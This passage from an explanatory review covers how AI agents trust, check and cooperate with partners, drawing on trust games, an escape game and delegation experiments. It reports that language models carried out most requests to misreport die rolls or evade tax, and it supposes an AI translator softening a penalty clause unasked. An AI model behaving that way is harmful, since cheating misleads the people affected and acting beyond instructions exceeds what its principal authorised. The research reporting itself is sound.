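Even if the preference is real, it may be very weak. If a model treats the unknown urn as half red, a $30 prize gives both urns an expected value of $15. The model had to pick one, so the slightest preference for known odds could produce the same choice every time. Such a weak preference is plausible for models that otherwise follow expected value closely, as Qwen3-4B did in Tak and colleagues' gambles with known odds when it reasoned before answering. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 were relatively rational in their risky choices.

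Suppose one model values the unknown urn like a 49% chance of winning, and another values it like a 20% chance. Both would always choose an urn with 25 red balls out of 50 over the unknown one. To tell the models apart, the experimenter could replace red balls in the known urn with black ones. The first model would switch to the unknown urn when the known one had 24 red balls (48%), but the second would switch only when it had nine (18%). The switching point gives the model's matching probability for the unknown urn.

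The same change would help to detect recall of the textbook answer. Suppose the known urn has 40 winning balls out of 100, and the model can choose the winning colour for the unknown urn. Whichever colour it thinks is more common must have at least a 50% chance of being drawn, so choosing the known urn would lower its chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A model that was only repeating the textbook answer might still choose the known urn, while a slightly ambiguity-averse model would not.

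There is also some doubt about what urn choices measure in people. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's in which none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion could explain a preference for the known urn. Participants still chose much as people do in the usual experiments. Some may follow a simple rule, such as avoiding whatever the experimenter leaves vague, and a language model could have learned the same rule from human writing.

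Finally, the preference can change. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act sad, it chose the known urn somewhat more often. When they instead induced sadness by altering the model's internal activations, it chose the known urn less often, as sad people do. An agent's caution about unknown odds may therefore depend on the character its instructions describe, so a developer would need to test the agent with the instructions it will use.

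### From urns to counterparts

Urn choices are also weak evidence about how a model treats other agents. Li and colleagues found that students disliked unknown odds when they bet on cards, but not when they bet on what a trustee would do. A language model might show the same pattern, or it might dislike unknown odds only when it bets on another agent's behavior.

Few studies vary what an AI trustor knows about its counterpart's reliability. Xie and colleagues tested only known odds, while Ou and colleagues varied the trustor's character and the number of rounds. Kumar and colleagues came closest by showing the trustor the counterpart's record in some games but not in others. But a generous record also makes a trustor more optimistic, so a larger transfer after seeing one doesn't show that the trustor dislikes unknown odds.

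There seems to be no direct evidence yet on whether AI agents are ambiguity-averse about the agents they rely on. A limited search found no experiment that gave AI trustors a stated success rate in one condition, a range in another and no information in a third, and none that measured an AI trustor's matching probabilities.

### A comparison that would answer the question

An experiment with four conditions could provide this evidence. Each would use the payoffs from Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, in which the trustor can keep a sure 10 points or take a chance on getting either 15 or 8. In the lottery conditions, another agent would get the trustee's points but make no decision, as in their risky dictator game.

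These are invented results for an AI agent that plays many differently worded versions of each condition:

| Condition | What the trustor knows | How often it takes the chance (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Known lottery | 50 of 100 balls give the good outcome | 70% |
| Unknown lottery | Some of 100 balls give the good outcome | 50% |
| Agent with a record | 50 of 100 agents share, and one of them is the counterpart | 65% |
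| Agent without a record | Some of 100 agents share, and one of them is the counterpart | 45% |

The experimenter draws the ball or the counterpart at random. In the third condition, all 100 agents have already made their decisions, so the record gives the exact odds. An ordinary track record wouldn't give exact odds, because the counterpart might have changed since it was made.

If the experimenter ran only the known lottery and the agent without a record, the 25-point gap between them might look like distrust of other agents. The other two conditions suggest a different explanation:

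- **Unknown odds in a lottery.** The trustor takes the chance 20 points less often in the unknown lottery than in the known one. No agent decides the outcome in either, so betrayal aversion can't be the cause.
- **Relying on an agent.** The trustor takes the chance 5 points less often with the agent that has a record than in the known lottery. The odds are the same, so this gap reflects betrayal aversion or some other reluctance to depend on an agent.
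- **Unknown odds with an agent.** The trustor takes the chance 20 points less often when the agent has no record than when it has one.

Not knowing the odds therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 points, and relying on an agent accounts for the other 5. Giving a counterpart a credible record would raise reliance on it from 45% to 65%. Removing the trustor's reluctance to depend on agents would raise reliance only to 50%.

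This conclusion depends on including the agent with a record. Suppose the trustor had relied on that agent 70% of the time, as often as on the known lottery. This would indicate no general reluctance to rely on agents. A missing record would then lower reliance by 25 percentage points, compared with 20 for missing odds in the lottery, and the extra 5 points would be specific to agents of unknown reliability. The other three conditions alone can't distinguish this effect from a general reluctance to rely on agents.

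The experimenter could also give the trustor a range, such as "between 40 and 60 of the 100 agents share". If reliance falls as the range widens around the same midpoint, the trustor is probably reacting to the lack of information. But it could instead be assuming the worst number in each range, so the experimenter would still need to measure its beliefs.

### Why beliefs matter

The 20-point gap between the lotteries shows ambiguity aversion only if the trustor thinks the unknown lottery is as good as the known one. To check this, the experimenter needs the trustor's beliefs and its reliance on known lotteries with other odds. Suppose these additional results, also invented:

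| Stated chance of a good outcome | How often the trustor takes the chance (invented) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 85% |

If the trustor thinks the unknown lottery has a 40% chance of a good outcome, we would expect it to accept the lottery 50% of the time, which it did. Pessimism would then explain the whole gap, but it would explain none of the gap if the trustor thinks the chance is 50%.

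A trustor's beliefs about an agent can also hide its caution. Suppose the trustor thinks an agent without a record has a 60% chance of sharing. It would take a lottery with known odds of 60% in 85% of cases, but it relies on the agent in only 45%. Unknown odds and reluctance to depend on an agent therefore lower its reliance by a combined 40 points, rather than 25.

Asking the model for its estimate may not be enough. In Kumar and colleagues' study, OLMo forecast a profit from sending all its money but sent little. Yan and colleagues' method doesn't solve this problem, because their models answered as observers with nothing at stake. Matching probabilities are more suitable because they come from choices between bets.

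Suppose an AI trustor has these matching probabilities, again invented:

| | Bet on a good outcome | Bet on a bad outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown lottery | 45% | 45% | 90% |
| Agent without a record | 55% | 35% | 90% |

The total is 10 points short of 100% in both rows, so the trustor is equally averse to unknown odds from the lottery and from the agent. If we also assume that it responds normally to likelihood, we can estimate its beliefs by dividing the missing 10 points equally between the two bets. The estimates are a 50% chance of a good outcome from the lottery and a 60% chance from the agent. Testing that assumption would require giving the counterpart at least three options, as Li and colleagues did.

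Tak and colleagues used a similar procedure with known odds. They offered models a sure $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A consistent model should switch from the sure amount to the gamble once. An experimenter could find a matching probability by replacing the sure amount with a bet on the counterpart and giving both bets the same prize. A model that switched back and forth would have no clear matching probability. This could be a problem for models that don't reason before answering, which were less consistent across Tak and colleagues' tests.

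### Practical difficulties

The wording would need to be the same in every condition. In one game, Xie and colleagues asked whether the model would "trust the other player" even though a random draw decided the outcome. A model might react to the word "trust" rather than to the odds. Asking whether the model wants to take the chance would avoid this.

Random answers would make the gaps look smaller. If a fifth of the trustor's answers were coin tosses, the 70% in the known lottery would become 66% and the 50% in the unknown one would stay the same, so a 20-point gap would shrink to 16. How much a model's answers vary depends on a setting called *temperature*. Helzner found that GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures, but found no clear trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An experimenter should therefore use the same temperature in all four conditions.

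Detecting small gaps would also require a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about 90 independent answers in each condition. Detecting the difference between 50% and 45% would take about 1,560 per condition. Repeating one prompt 1,560 times would show only how the model responds to that prompt, so the experimenter would also need to vary the wording, the prizes and the description of the counterpart.

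## Does paying to check a partner measure trust better?

Whether a trustor pays to check a counterpart's work can also show how much it trusts that counterpart. Unlike sending money in a trust game, skipping a check gives the counterpart nothing, so generosity can't be mistaken for trust. This choice is also closer to real work, since the purchasing agent has to decide whether to check a translation, not how many dollars to send the translator. But an agent may also skip checks because they cost too much, because it has learned a routine that makes them unnecessary, or because it wouldn't use the work anyway.

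### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, argue that trust games don't separate trust from cooperation, even though trust is only one cause of cooperation. They define trust as reduced *monitoring*, meaning that the trustor stops checking whether each of its partner's actions was cooperative. A researcher can observe this in a person or a program without knowing what either believes.

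They tested whether this habit could survive in a simulated population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. Pairs of players meet for about 50 rounds. Each earns 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. A player has to pay to find out what its partner did, and in many of the simulations this costs a quarter of a point. Two of the strategies always cooperate or always defect, and never check. The other three are:

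- **Tit-for-tat** cooperates at first and then copies the partner's previous move, so it pays for a check every round.
- **Trust-based cooperation** starts the same way. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, this strategy cooperates and checks in only a quarter of rounds. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for good.
- **Trust-based defection** cooperates until its partner would start to trust it, then defects in every round.

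Two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.75 points per round after deductions for their checks. Two trust-based cooperators check in the first three rounds and in about a quarter of the other 47, so they each earn about 0.93. An exploiter defects against a trust-based cooperator about four times before a check catches it, and earns nothing after that.

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when checks had a moderate cost. Adding the two trust-based strategies raised cooperation at every checking cost Perret and colleagues tried. It had little effect in *stag hunts*, games in which a player does best by cooperating if the other player does too, because players who always cooperate and never check already do well. But trust-based strategies did help in stag hunts when players sometimes defected by accident. A trusting player overlooks most accidents, while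 a tit-for-tat player retaliates and can start a long series of defections.

The best amount of checking depended on the game. When trusting players checked in only 4% of rounds instead of 25%, cooperation rose in stag hunts but fell in the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is more tempting. The model fixes these rates in advance, and players can't rebuild lost trust. The results support the claim in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) that trust is a mental shortcut that simplifies dealings with others. That paper covered only the prisoner's dilemma. The results show that checking less can help, but not that language models check less when it does.

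How often people check a partner depends on more than trust. In *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020) let 37 participants keep €6 or invest it in a trustee, who would receive €24 and either return half or keep everything. Before deciding, participants could look at up to 25 of the trustee's past decisions. They looked at fewer when each one cost 5 cents, and also when looking was free but the trustee would find out how many they had viewed. Most often, they believed that checking would make the trustee less likely to return money.

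Participants also looked at fewer decisions when the record was clearly good or clearly bad than when it was mixed. In the model that best explained their behaviour, they stopped once their uncertainty fell to a tolerable level. Few checks may therefore mean that a trustor is confident the trustee will cheat.

### When does it pay to stop checking?

Let *p* be the counterpart's reliability, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the loss that a check would prevent if the work contains an error. Relying on unchecked work loses (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so a check is worthwhile when:

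(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

For the purchasing agent, *c* is 4 and *L* is 24 (the loss of 30 minus the 6 it would spend on its own translation), which gives the same 83% threshold as before.

Suppose that the loss is ten times the cost of a check, *c*, so that checking is worthwhile only below a reliability of 90%. The trustor doesn't know the counterpart's reliability and starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* successes and no failures, the chance that the next job fails is 1/(*n* + 2), so the expected loss without a check is 10*c*/(*n* + 2). This equals *c* after 8 successes and falls below it after 9, when the trustor stops checking.

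A trustor that is averse to ambiguity might consider many priors and act on the worst one. Suppose each prior has a *strength* of 2, meaning that it counts as much as two observed jobs, as the uniform prior does, and that the starting estimates of reliability range from 0% to 100%. The worst prior counts as two failures, so after *n* successes the chance that the next job fails is 2/(*n* + 2). The expected loss now equals the cost of a check after 18 successes, so the trustor stops checking after 19.

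But a trustor with a single prior can also stop after 19 successes:

| Trustor | Starting estimate of reliability | Strength of prior | Chance the next job fails after *n* successes | Successes before checks stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 50% | 2 | 1/(*n* + 2) | 9 |
| Assumes the worst | 0% to 100% | 2 | 2/(*n* + 2) | 19 |
| Pessimist | 30% | 3 | 2.1/(*n* + 3) | 19 |
| Optimist who learns slowly | 75% | 12 | 3/(*n* + 12) | 19 |

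If a trustor stops checking after 19 successes, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether it dislikes unknown odds, started out pessimistic, or was hard to persuade. Checking alone therefore can't identify ambiguity aversion. The researcher would also need to offer the trustor bets on both success and failure, as in Li and colleagues' method.

The benchmark also assumes that checks catch every error. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when an imperfect check is worth paying for if the agent can also decline to act. Suppose 10% of translations contain an error and a check gives the right verdict 90% of the time. A translation that passes still has about a 1.2% chance of containing an error. If an error costs more than 82 times as much as doing without the translation, the agent should decline it even if it passes. Checking would then waste money, so the agent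 would never check the translator even though it doesn't trust it.

### An escape game with a scripted partner

Chen's survival game tests whether AI agents check a partner less as its record improves. Four agents, A to D, play a series of games in which they try to escape from a room. Each receives one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the password combines the four answers. A public record shows which agents support an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of the following:

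- **Verify.** It pays one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently. Each agent starts with four coins.
- **Volunteer.** It submits a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.
- **Pass.** It does nothing.

If nobody volunteers in a round, a randomly chosen surviving agent dies. Agents that escape score one point for each coin they have left, and the others score nothing.

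The model under test plays A, B and C, while a script plays D. Chen decides in advance which of D's answers will be wrong. The agents are never told which, but they can infer that an answer is wrong if one of them solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer. If a volunteer dies, the agents learn only that some part of the password was wrong.

Some models check often no matter who their partner is, so Chen compares each model with a *memoryless* copy of itself, which reasons normally within a game but remembers nothing from earlier games. If the model with memory checks less than its copy, Chen counts the difference as trust.

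In one condition D is always right. In the others, D fails in game 1 only, in games 1 and 2, in games 1 to 3, in games 4 and 5, or in games 1 and 5. Each model played ten series of 11 games for every schedule with failures and five series with a flawless D. Its memoryless copy played at least 50 separate games in the comparison condition, where D was right. These are the average numbers of checks per game by the three agents combined:

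| Model | Memoryless copy | D never fails | D fails in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a flawless partner, Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks a game to 1.3. The four larger models cut their checks by 58% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, going from 6.2 to 5.7, and the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence on GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen reports its drop as significant in the main text but as not significant in the appendix.

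Gemini 2.5 Flash may have recognized that its partner was reliable and kept checking anyway. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested different models and found that most of them, including fairly small ones, could pick the most reliable of several peers from the peers' past answers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions.

### How the models responded to failures

Checks rose again when D failed after a good start. When the failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus made 2.51 checks a game, compared with 1.33 when D never failed, and Sonnet made 2.87, compared with 2.20.

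The models differed in whom they checked. After one failure in game 1, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless copy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 28% and 3%. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory, as they would if they spread their checks evenly over the four puzzles. Chen concludes that these two respond to a failure by rechecking the whole team, so that one unreliable agent raises costs for everyone.

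This conclusion depends on the comparison with the memoryless copies. When D never failed, Opus aimed only 12% of its checks at D, so one failure doubled D's share. Multiplying the averages suggests that Opus made about 0.8 more checks per game after the failure and aimed nearly half of them at D. Sonnet's total stayed the same, so it didn't recheck the team.

Suspicion eased as D gave correct answers again, but for most models it didn't fall within the 11 games to the level reached with a flawless partner. The timing of the failures mattered a lot. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the agents remember their history as a simplified story, in which two failures in a row establish that D is unreliable but two scattered failures don't.

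Counting failures alone would not produce such a large gap. Across the games in which D was right, a trustor with a uniform prior would on average estimate D's chance of failing at 42% with adjacent failures and 39% with scattered ones. But the agents may have missed some failures. By game 5 they might have been checking D so rarely that nobody traced the wrong password to D's answer. To test this, Chen could announce each failure and see if the gap remains.

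### Why the trusting models scored higher

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score in every condition, from 3.80 points with a flawless D to 2.60 when D failed three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. The ranking of the other models varied by condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Sonnet with a flawless D (3.79 against 3.08) but lower when D failed in games 1 and 2 (1.92 against 2.71).

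Gemini 2.5 Flash lost mostly because its agents hesitated to volunteer. In the conditions with failures, they volunteered about half as often as GPT-5.1's agents, and 99% of their deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen therefore warns against maximal suspicion, because constant checking doesn't make a system safe when delay is harmful.

But this game penalizes delay. Suppose an agent with four coins is sure of every part of the password except D's. If it volunteers without checking, its expected score is 4p, where p is D's reliability. Checking uses one coin and takes up the round. If nobody else volunteers, the agent has a 25% chance of dying before it can use what it learned, so its expected score is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. Checking therefore gives a higher expected score only when D's reliability is below about 56%. A trustor with a uniform prior would estimate that reliability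 at 67% after one correct answer and stop checking.

The models that check most might win in a game where agents could wait safely and a wrong password killed the whole team. An agent may also pass because it wants another agent to take the risk of volunteering, so passing doesn't always show distrust.

### Do fewer checks mean more trust?

Chen considers several other reasons why a model might check less. If it had only learned that checks are expensive, it should check less regardless of D's record, but the record made a difference. Better arithmetic can't explain that difference, because the puzzles were equally easy in every condition. Comparing each model with its own memoryless copy controls for differences in general caution. The agents' notes on past games might simply have included an instruction to stop checking, but Chen replies that trust based on experience means recording a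 partner's history and acting on it. The same reply applies to the objection that the models are just updating probabilities.

These replies don't rule out that the team learned a routine. A memoryless copy has forgotten not only D's record but also how its other teammates behave and how the game usually goes. Agents that remember earlier successes may volunteer in the first round, which leaves fewer rounds for checking. One of the Opus agents explained that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in which everyone escaped in one round. This describes the whole team's routine, though Chen cites it as evidence that the agent trusted D.

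A better comparison is between teams that all have memory but have seen different records from D. Opus made 3.53 fewer checks than its memoryless copy when D was flawless and 2.75 fewer when D had failed in game 1, so only 0.78 of the reduction clearly depended on D's clean record. For GPT-5.1, 0.76 of the 2.38 reduction did. Sonnet made 2.20 checks with a flawless D and 2.19 after the early failure, so none of its reduction clearly depended on the clean record. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reduction disappeared after the failure, which is the strongest evidence of trust in D by this measure. These figures may understate trust, because D gave ten correct answers after failing and may have regained some of it.

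Another problem is that total checks combine checks of D with checks of A, B and C. The memoryless copy of GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.2 times per game, so trusting D more could explain at most 0.2 of GPT-5.1's 2.38-check reduction. The rest came from checking A, B and C less. These were copies of the same model, and Chen didn't vary their reliability. GPT-5.1 may well have learned to trust them, but the experiment can't distinguish this from learning a routine.

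The number of checks aimed at D would be a better measure than the total number of checks. Sonnet's total stayed between 2.11 and 2.20 in five of the six conditions, but the share aimed at D ranged from 24% to 57%. Another control group could be added in which agents remember earlier games but meet a new D each time, so that they would know the routine but nothing about their current partner.

The experiment also uses only one- and two-digit arithmetic puzzles, and each condition has just five to ten series, so differences between models are only descriptive. Unlike the exploiters in Perret and colleagues' model, D never waits for the others to stop checking before it cheats.

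### Comparing checks with the best possible decision

Chen's measure shows whether a model checks its partner less than a copy of itself without memory does, but not whether it checks the right amount. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated the best choice at every step of 324 short scenarios. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner or pay for a backup.

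In one scenario, the partner is either good, succeeding 90% of the time, or weak, succeeding 30% of the time. The model starts with the correct probability that the partner is good, 70%. A success on the first job raises this to 87.5%, but a software update then has a 40% chance of replacing the partner's state with a new one, good or weak with equal probability. This lowers the chance that the partner is good to 72.5%. Delegating the final job then has an expected loss of 3.18, less than the loss of 3.50 from using a backup. If the partner had failed the first job, the expected loss from delegating would be 5.88, and the backup would be better.

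In 74 of the scenarios, the model could first pay to test one of two partners. Testing was a waste of money in 32 of them and worthwhile in the other 42.

| Model | Unnecessary tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | All three decisions right (324 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 56.5% |
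| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 62.3% |

Six of the seven models bought a total of 108 unnecessary tests. Of these, 61 would have had no expected benefit even if they were free, because the result wouldn't improve any later decision. Others were informative but too expensive. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that lowered their expected later losses by 0.046.

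Frequent testing also doesn't mean that a model makes good use of evidence. Sometimes an agent can learn about a partner just by giving it work. For example, an agent that follows one adviser's route finds out whether that adviser was right. If it reserves two advisers' routes, it learns only whether at least one of them was right. Chu and Huang compared seven pairs of similar scenarios in which learning about the partner was worth its immediate cost. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the formal audit in all seven, but never chose the ordinary work that would have taught it about its partner. Chu and Huang conclude that the number of checks alone is a poor measure of calibrated trust.

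Better estimates of reliability didn't consistently fix these mistakes. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones. Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so some of these changes may be random.

These scenarios specify the starting probabilities, so the unnecessary tests aren't a reaction to unknown odds. To measure that reaction, researchers could withhold the starting probabilities in half the scenarios and count how many more tests each model buys. They would still need to measure which probabilities each model uses instead, because pessimistic estimates of a partner's reliability would also lead it to buy more tests.

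## Does cooperation change when people hand their decisions to AI agents?

Handing decisions to AI agents has raised cooperation in some experiments and lowered it in others. *Delegation* means having another party decide or act on one's behalf, as the manufacturer does with its purchasing agent. It can change what the person delegating chooses to do, and also how the other side responds if they know a machine is deciding.

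### Why delegation could help or harm

Delegating a decision to a program can work as a commitment. In Bohnet and colleagues' yes-or-no trust game, if the trustor expects a selfish trustee not to share, the trustor refuses to trust and both players get 10 points. Suppose the trustee has to hand the decision to a program before the game starts, and the trustor can read the program. A selfish trustee would choose a program that shares, because the trustor would then trust and the trustee would earn 15 points instead of 10. This only works if the trustor can read the program and nobody can change it later.

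A rule that the other side can't see may still keep its author from acting on temptation or anger. In a game with many rounds, someone who planned to contribute may stop out of resentment after another player contributes nothing. A program stops in response only if its author told it to.

On the other hand, people may find it easier to behave badly when an agent acts for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people could hire others to divide money for them, and tended to choose those who gave away the least. Delegation also makes intentions harder to read. In Cox's experiment, trustees returned money partly to repay the trustor for choosing to send it. If a machine made that choice, the trustee may feel there is nothing to repay.

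### Groups that play through agents

Fernández Domingos and colleagues used the *collective-risk dilemma*, a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90% chance of losing what they have left.

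If everyone contributes 2 units per round, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Reaching the target is therefore much better for the group, but each player would like the others to make the contributions.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
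| Six agents that people chose from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people programmed | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The agents followed simple rules and were not language models. Of the five on the list, three always contributed a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4), one contributed only when the other players had recently given little, and one contributed only when they had given enough. Participants who programmed an agent chose its first contribution, a threshold, and what it would give when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold.

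A model of human play overestimated how often people would choose the agent that never contributed, and underestimated how often they would choose the agent that always contributed 4. But the sample was small. With the two kinds of delegation combined, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 all-human groups. A difference at least this large would occur about 20% of the time if delegation had no effect.

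Mixed groups did no better than people alone, even though their agents came from groups that had succeeded. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, but the agents had contributed slightly more. Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

In a larger experiment, groups contributed more but did not succeed more often. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if the group fell short. At this risk, a player who contributes nothing to a group that fails keeps 20 on average, the same as a player who contributes a fair share to a group that succeeds. Some groups chose from three possible contributions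 per round and others from five.

People who delegated contributed something in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But with five possible contributions, only about half of the delegating groups reached the target of 80, compared with 91% of the other groups. With three possible contributions, success rates didn't differ significantly. Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of precision. People who play for themselves can adjust as the total approaches the target, while a program written in advance may overshoot or fall short. In the first game, delegating groups with three options overshot, contributing an average of 92.

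The researchers then surprised the groups with a second game, in which delegators could reprogram their agents. Delegators whose group had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose group had succeeded. Among groups that played for themselves, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, but only seven of these groups had failed. Delegators thus seem to stay willing to contribute when they can reprogram their agents.

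Neither experiment shows that commitment was the cause. The other players couldn't see the agents' rules, so the rules couldn't reassure them as the readable program in the trust game does. Setting the rules may have helped by making people decide calmly and in advance. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite some evidence for this from de Melo and co-authors, who found that people acted more fairly when they programmed an agent, and also when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. If the benefit comes from planning ahead, people could get it without an agent. A collective-risk experiment could test this by adding groups that write down a binding plan and carry it out themselves.

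### How people respond when ChatGPT decides for their partner

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied how people respond when someone else can delegate decisions to AI. They had 2,905 people play five games in pairs. ChatGPT could make decisions for one person in each pair, but both people still received the earnings.

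In some conditions, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over. In others, the supported person chose whether to delegate. The partner made two decisions in each game, one that applied if the person decided and one that applied if ChatGPT did. In another condition, the supported person could delegate secretly, so the partner made a single decision without knowing whether the person or ChatGPT was deciding.

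| Choice | When a person decides for the other side | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts in a yes-or-no trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in a stag hunt | 76% | 70% |

Trustees also returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them. All these differences were statistically significant.

The effect disappeared when people were unsure who was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues combined people's choices into an index of how those choices affected earnings. The index was 0.69 when people knew they faced a person, 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they didn't know. Supported participants secretly delegated 41% of their decisions, and their partners expected some of this. If the partners had weighted the two known cases accordingly, the index would have been about 0.67, but they seem to have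 behaved as if they were facing a person.

The question format may have contributed to this. Asking people for one choice for a person and another for ChatGPT encourages them to treat the two differently, while in the secret condition they made only one choice. Assigning different participants to each kind of partner would avoid the problem.

Dvorak and colleagues tested some explanations for the drop in trust. They found no evidence that people resented a partner for choosing to delegate, since generosity didn't differ significantly between deliberate delegation and a random takeover by ChatGPT. Personalizing ChatGPT with the partner's answers to seven personality questions didn't reduce the drop either. Participants did expect less kindness when ChatGPT was deciding, and reported caring less about equality. The researchers didn't vary these attitudes separately, so it is unclear how much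 each one contributed.

People can earn less in bargaining when they are labelled as AI, even if no AI is involved. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI, but people made every decision. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the rest from being left out of deals more often.

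Godazgar and colleagues told some groups that the AI players acted independently and others that they acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.16 per round in the first set of groups and £0.15 in the second. The difference wasn't significant, although the data don't rule out a modest effect. The manufacturer might therefore get worse terms by sending an AI agent to negotiate with people, even if the agent bargains exactly as the manufacturer's staff would.

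This penalty doesn't always appear. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. A chat before each game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and people who could chat cooperated no less with the model than people do with each other. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that when players saw only anonymous totals, the group's behaviour, not the partner's label, predicted cooperation. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, the AI was the partner, not somebody's delegate, so we don't know whether a chat would also restore trust in a person who delegates.

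### Dishonesty under delegation

People may also ask an agent to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-rolling task in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants earned one cent for each point reported over ten rolls, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them.

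| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were similar in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to delegate. They also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls instead of sorting participants into honest and dishonest.

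The researchers think a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. They randomly assigned participants to the kinds of instruction, so the experiment gives good evidence that the kind of instruction affects honesty. But their explanation doesn't account for the fall from 95% to 75%, which they hadn't expected, because a participant who writes "report 6 when the roll is 1" has spelled out the lie. Writing one dishonest rule may be easier than telling ten separate lies. If so, deciding in advance can make people less honest, even though it may make them more cooperative.

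How often the agent complies with requests to cheat also matters. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a person or a machine. In this task and a similar one about tax evasion, language models carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests for full cheating, compared with about 25% to 40% for human agents, even though refusing cost the human agents money.

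Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance with requests to misreport rolls. The most effective prohibition came at the end of the user's instructions and told the model that it was not permitted to misreport rolls. General reminders about honesty worked less well. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which developers have since replaced, so the compliance rates may not apply to current agents.

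Lying about a die roll differs from betraying a partner because no other player loses. Still, the results suggest how an AI translator could soften a penalty clause without being asked. The supplier may have told it only to get the best possible terms.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

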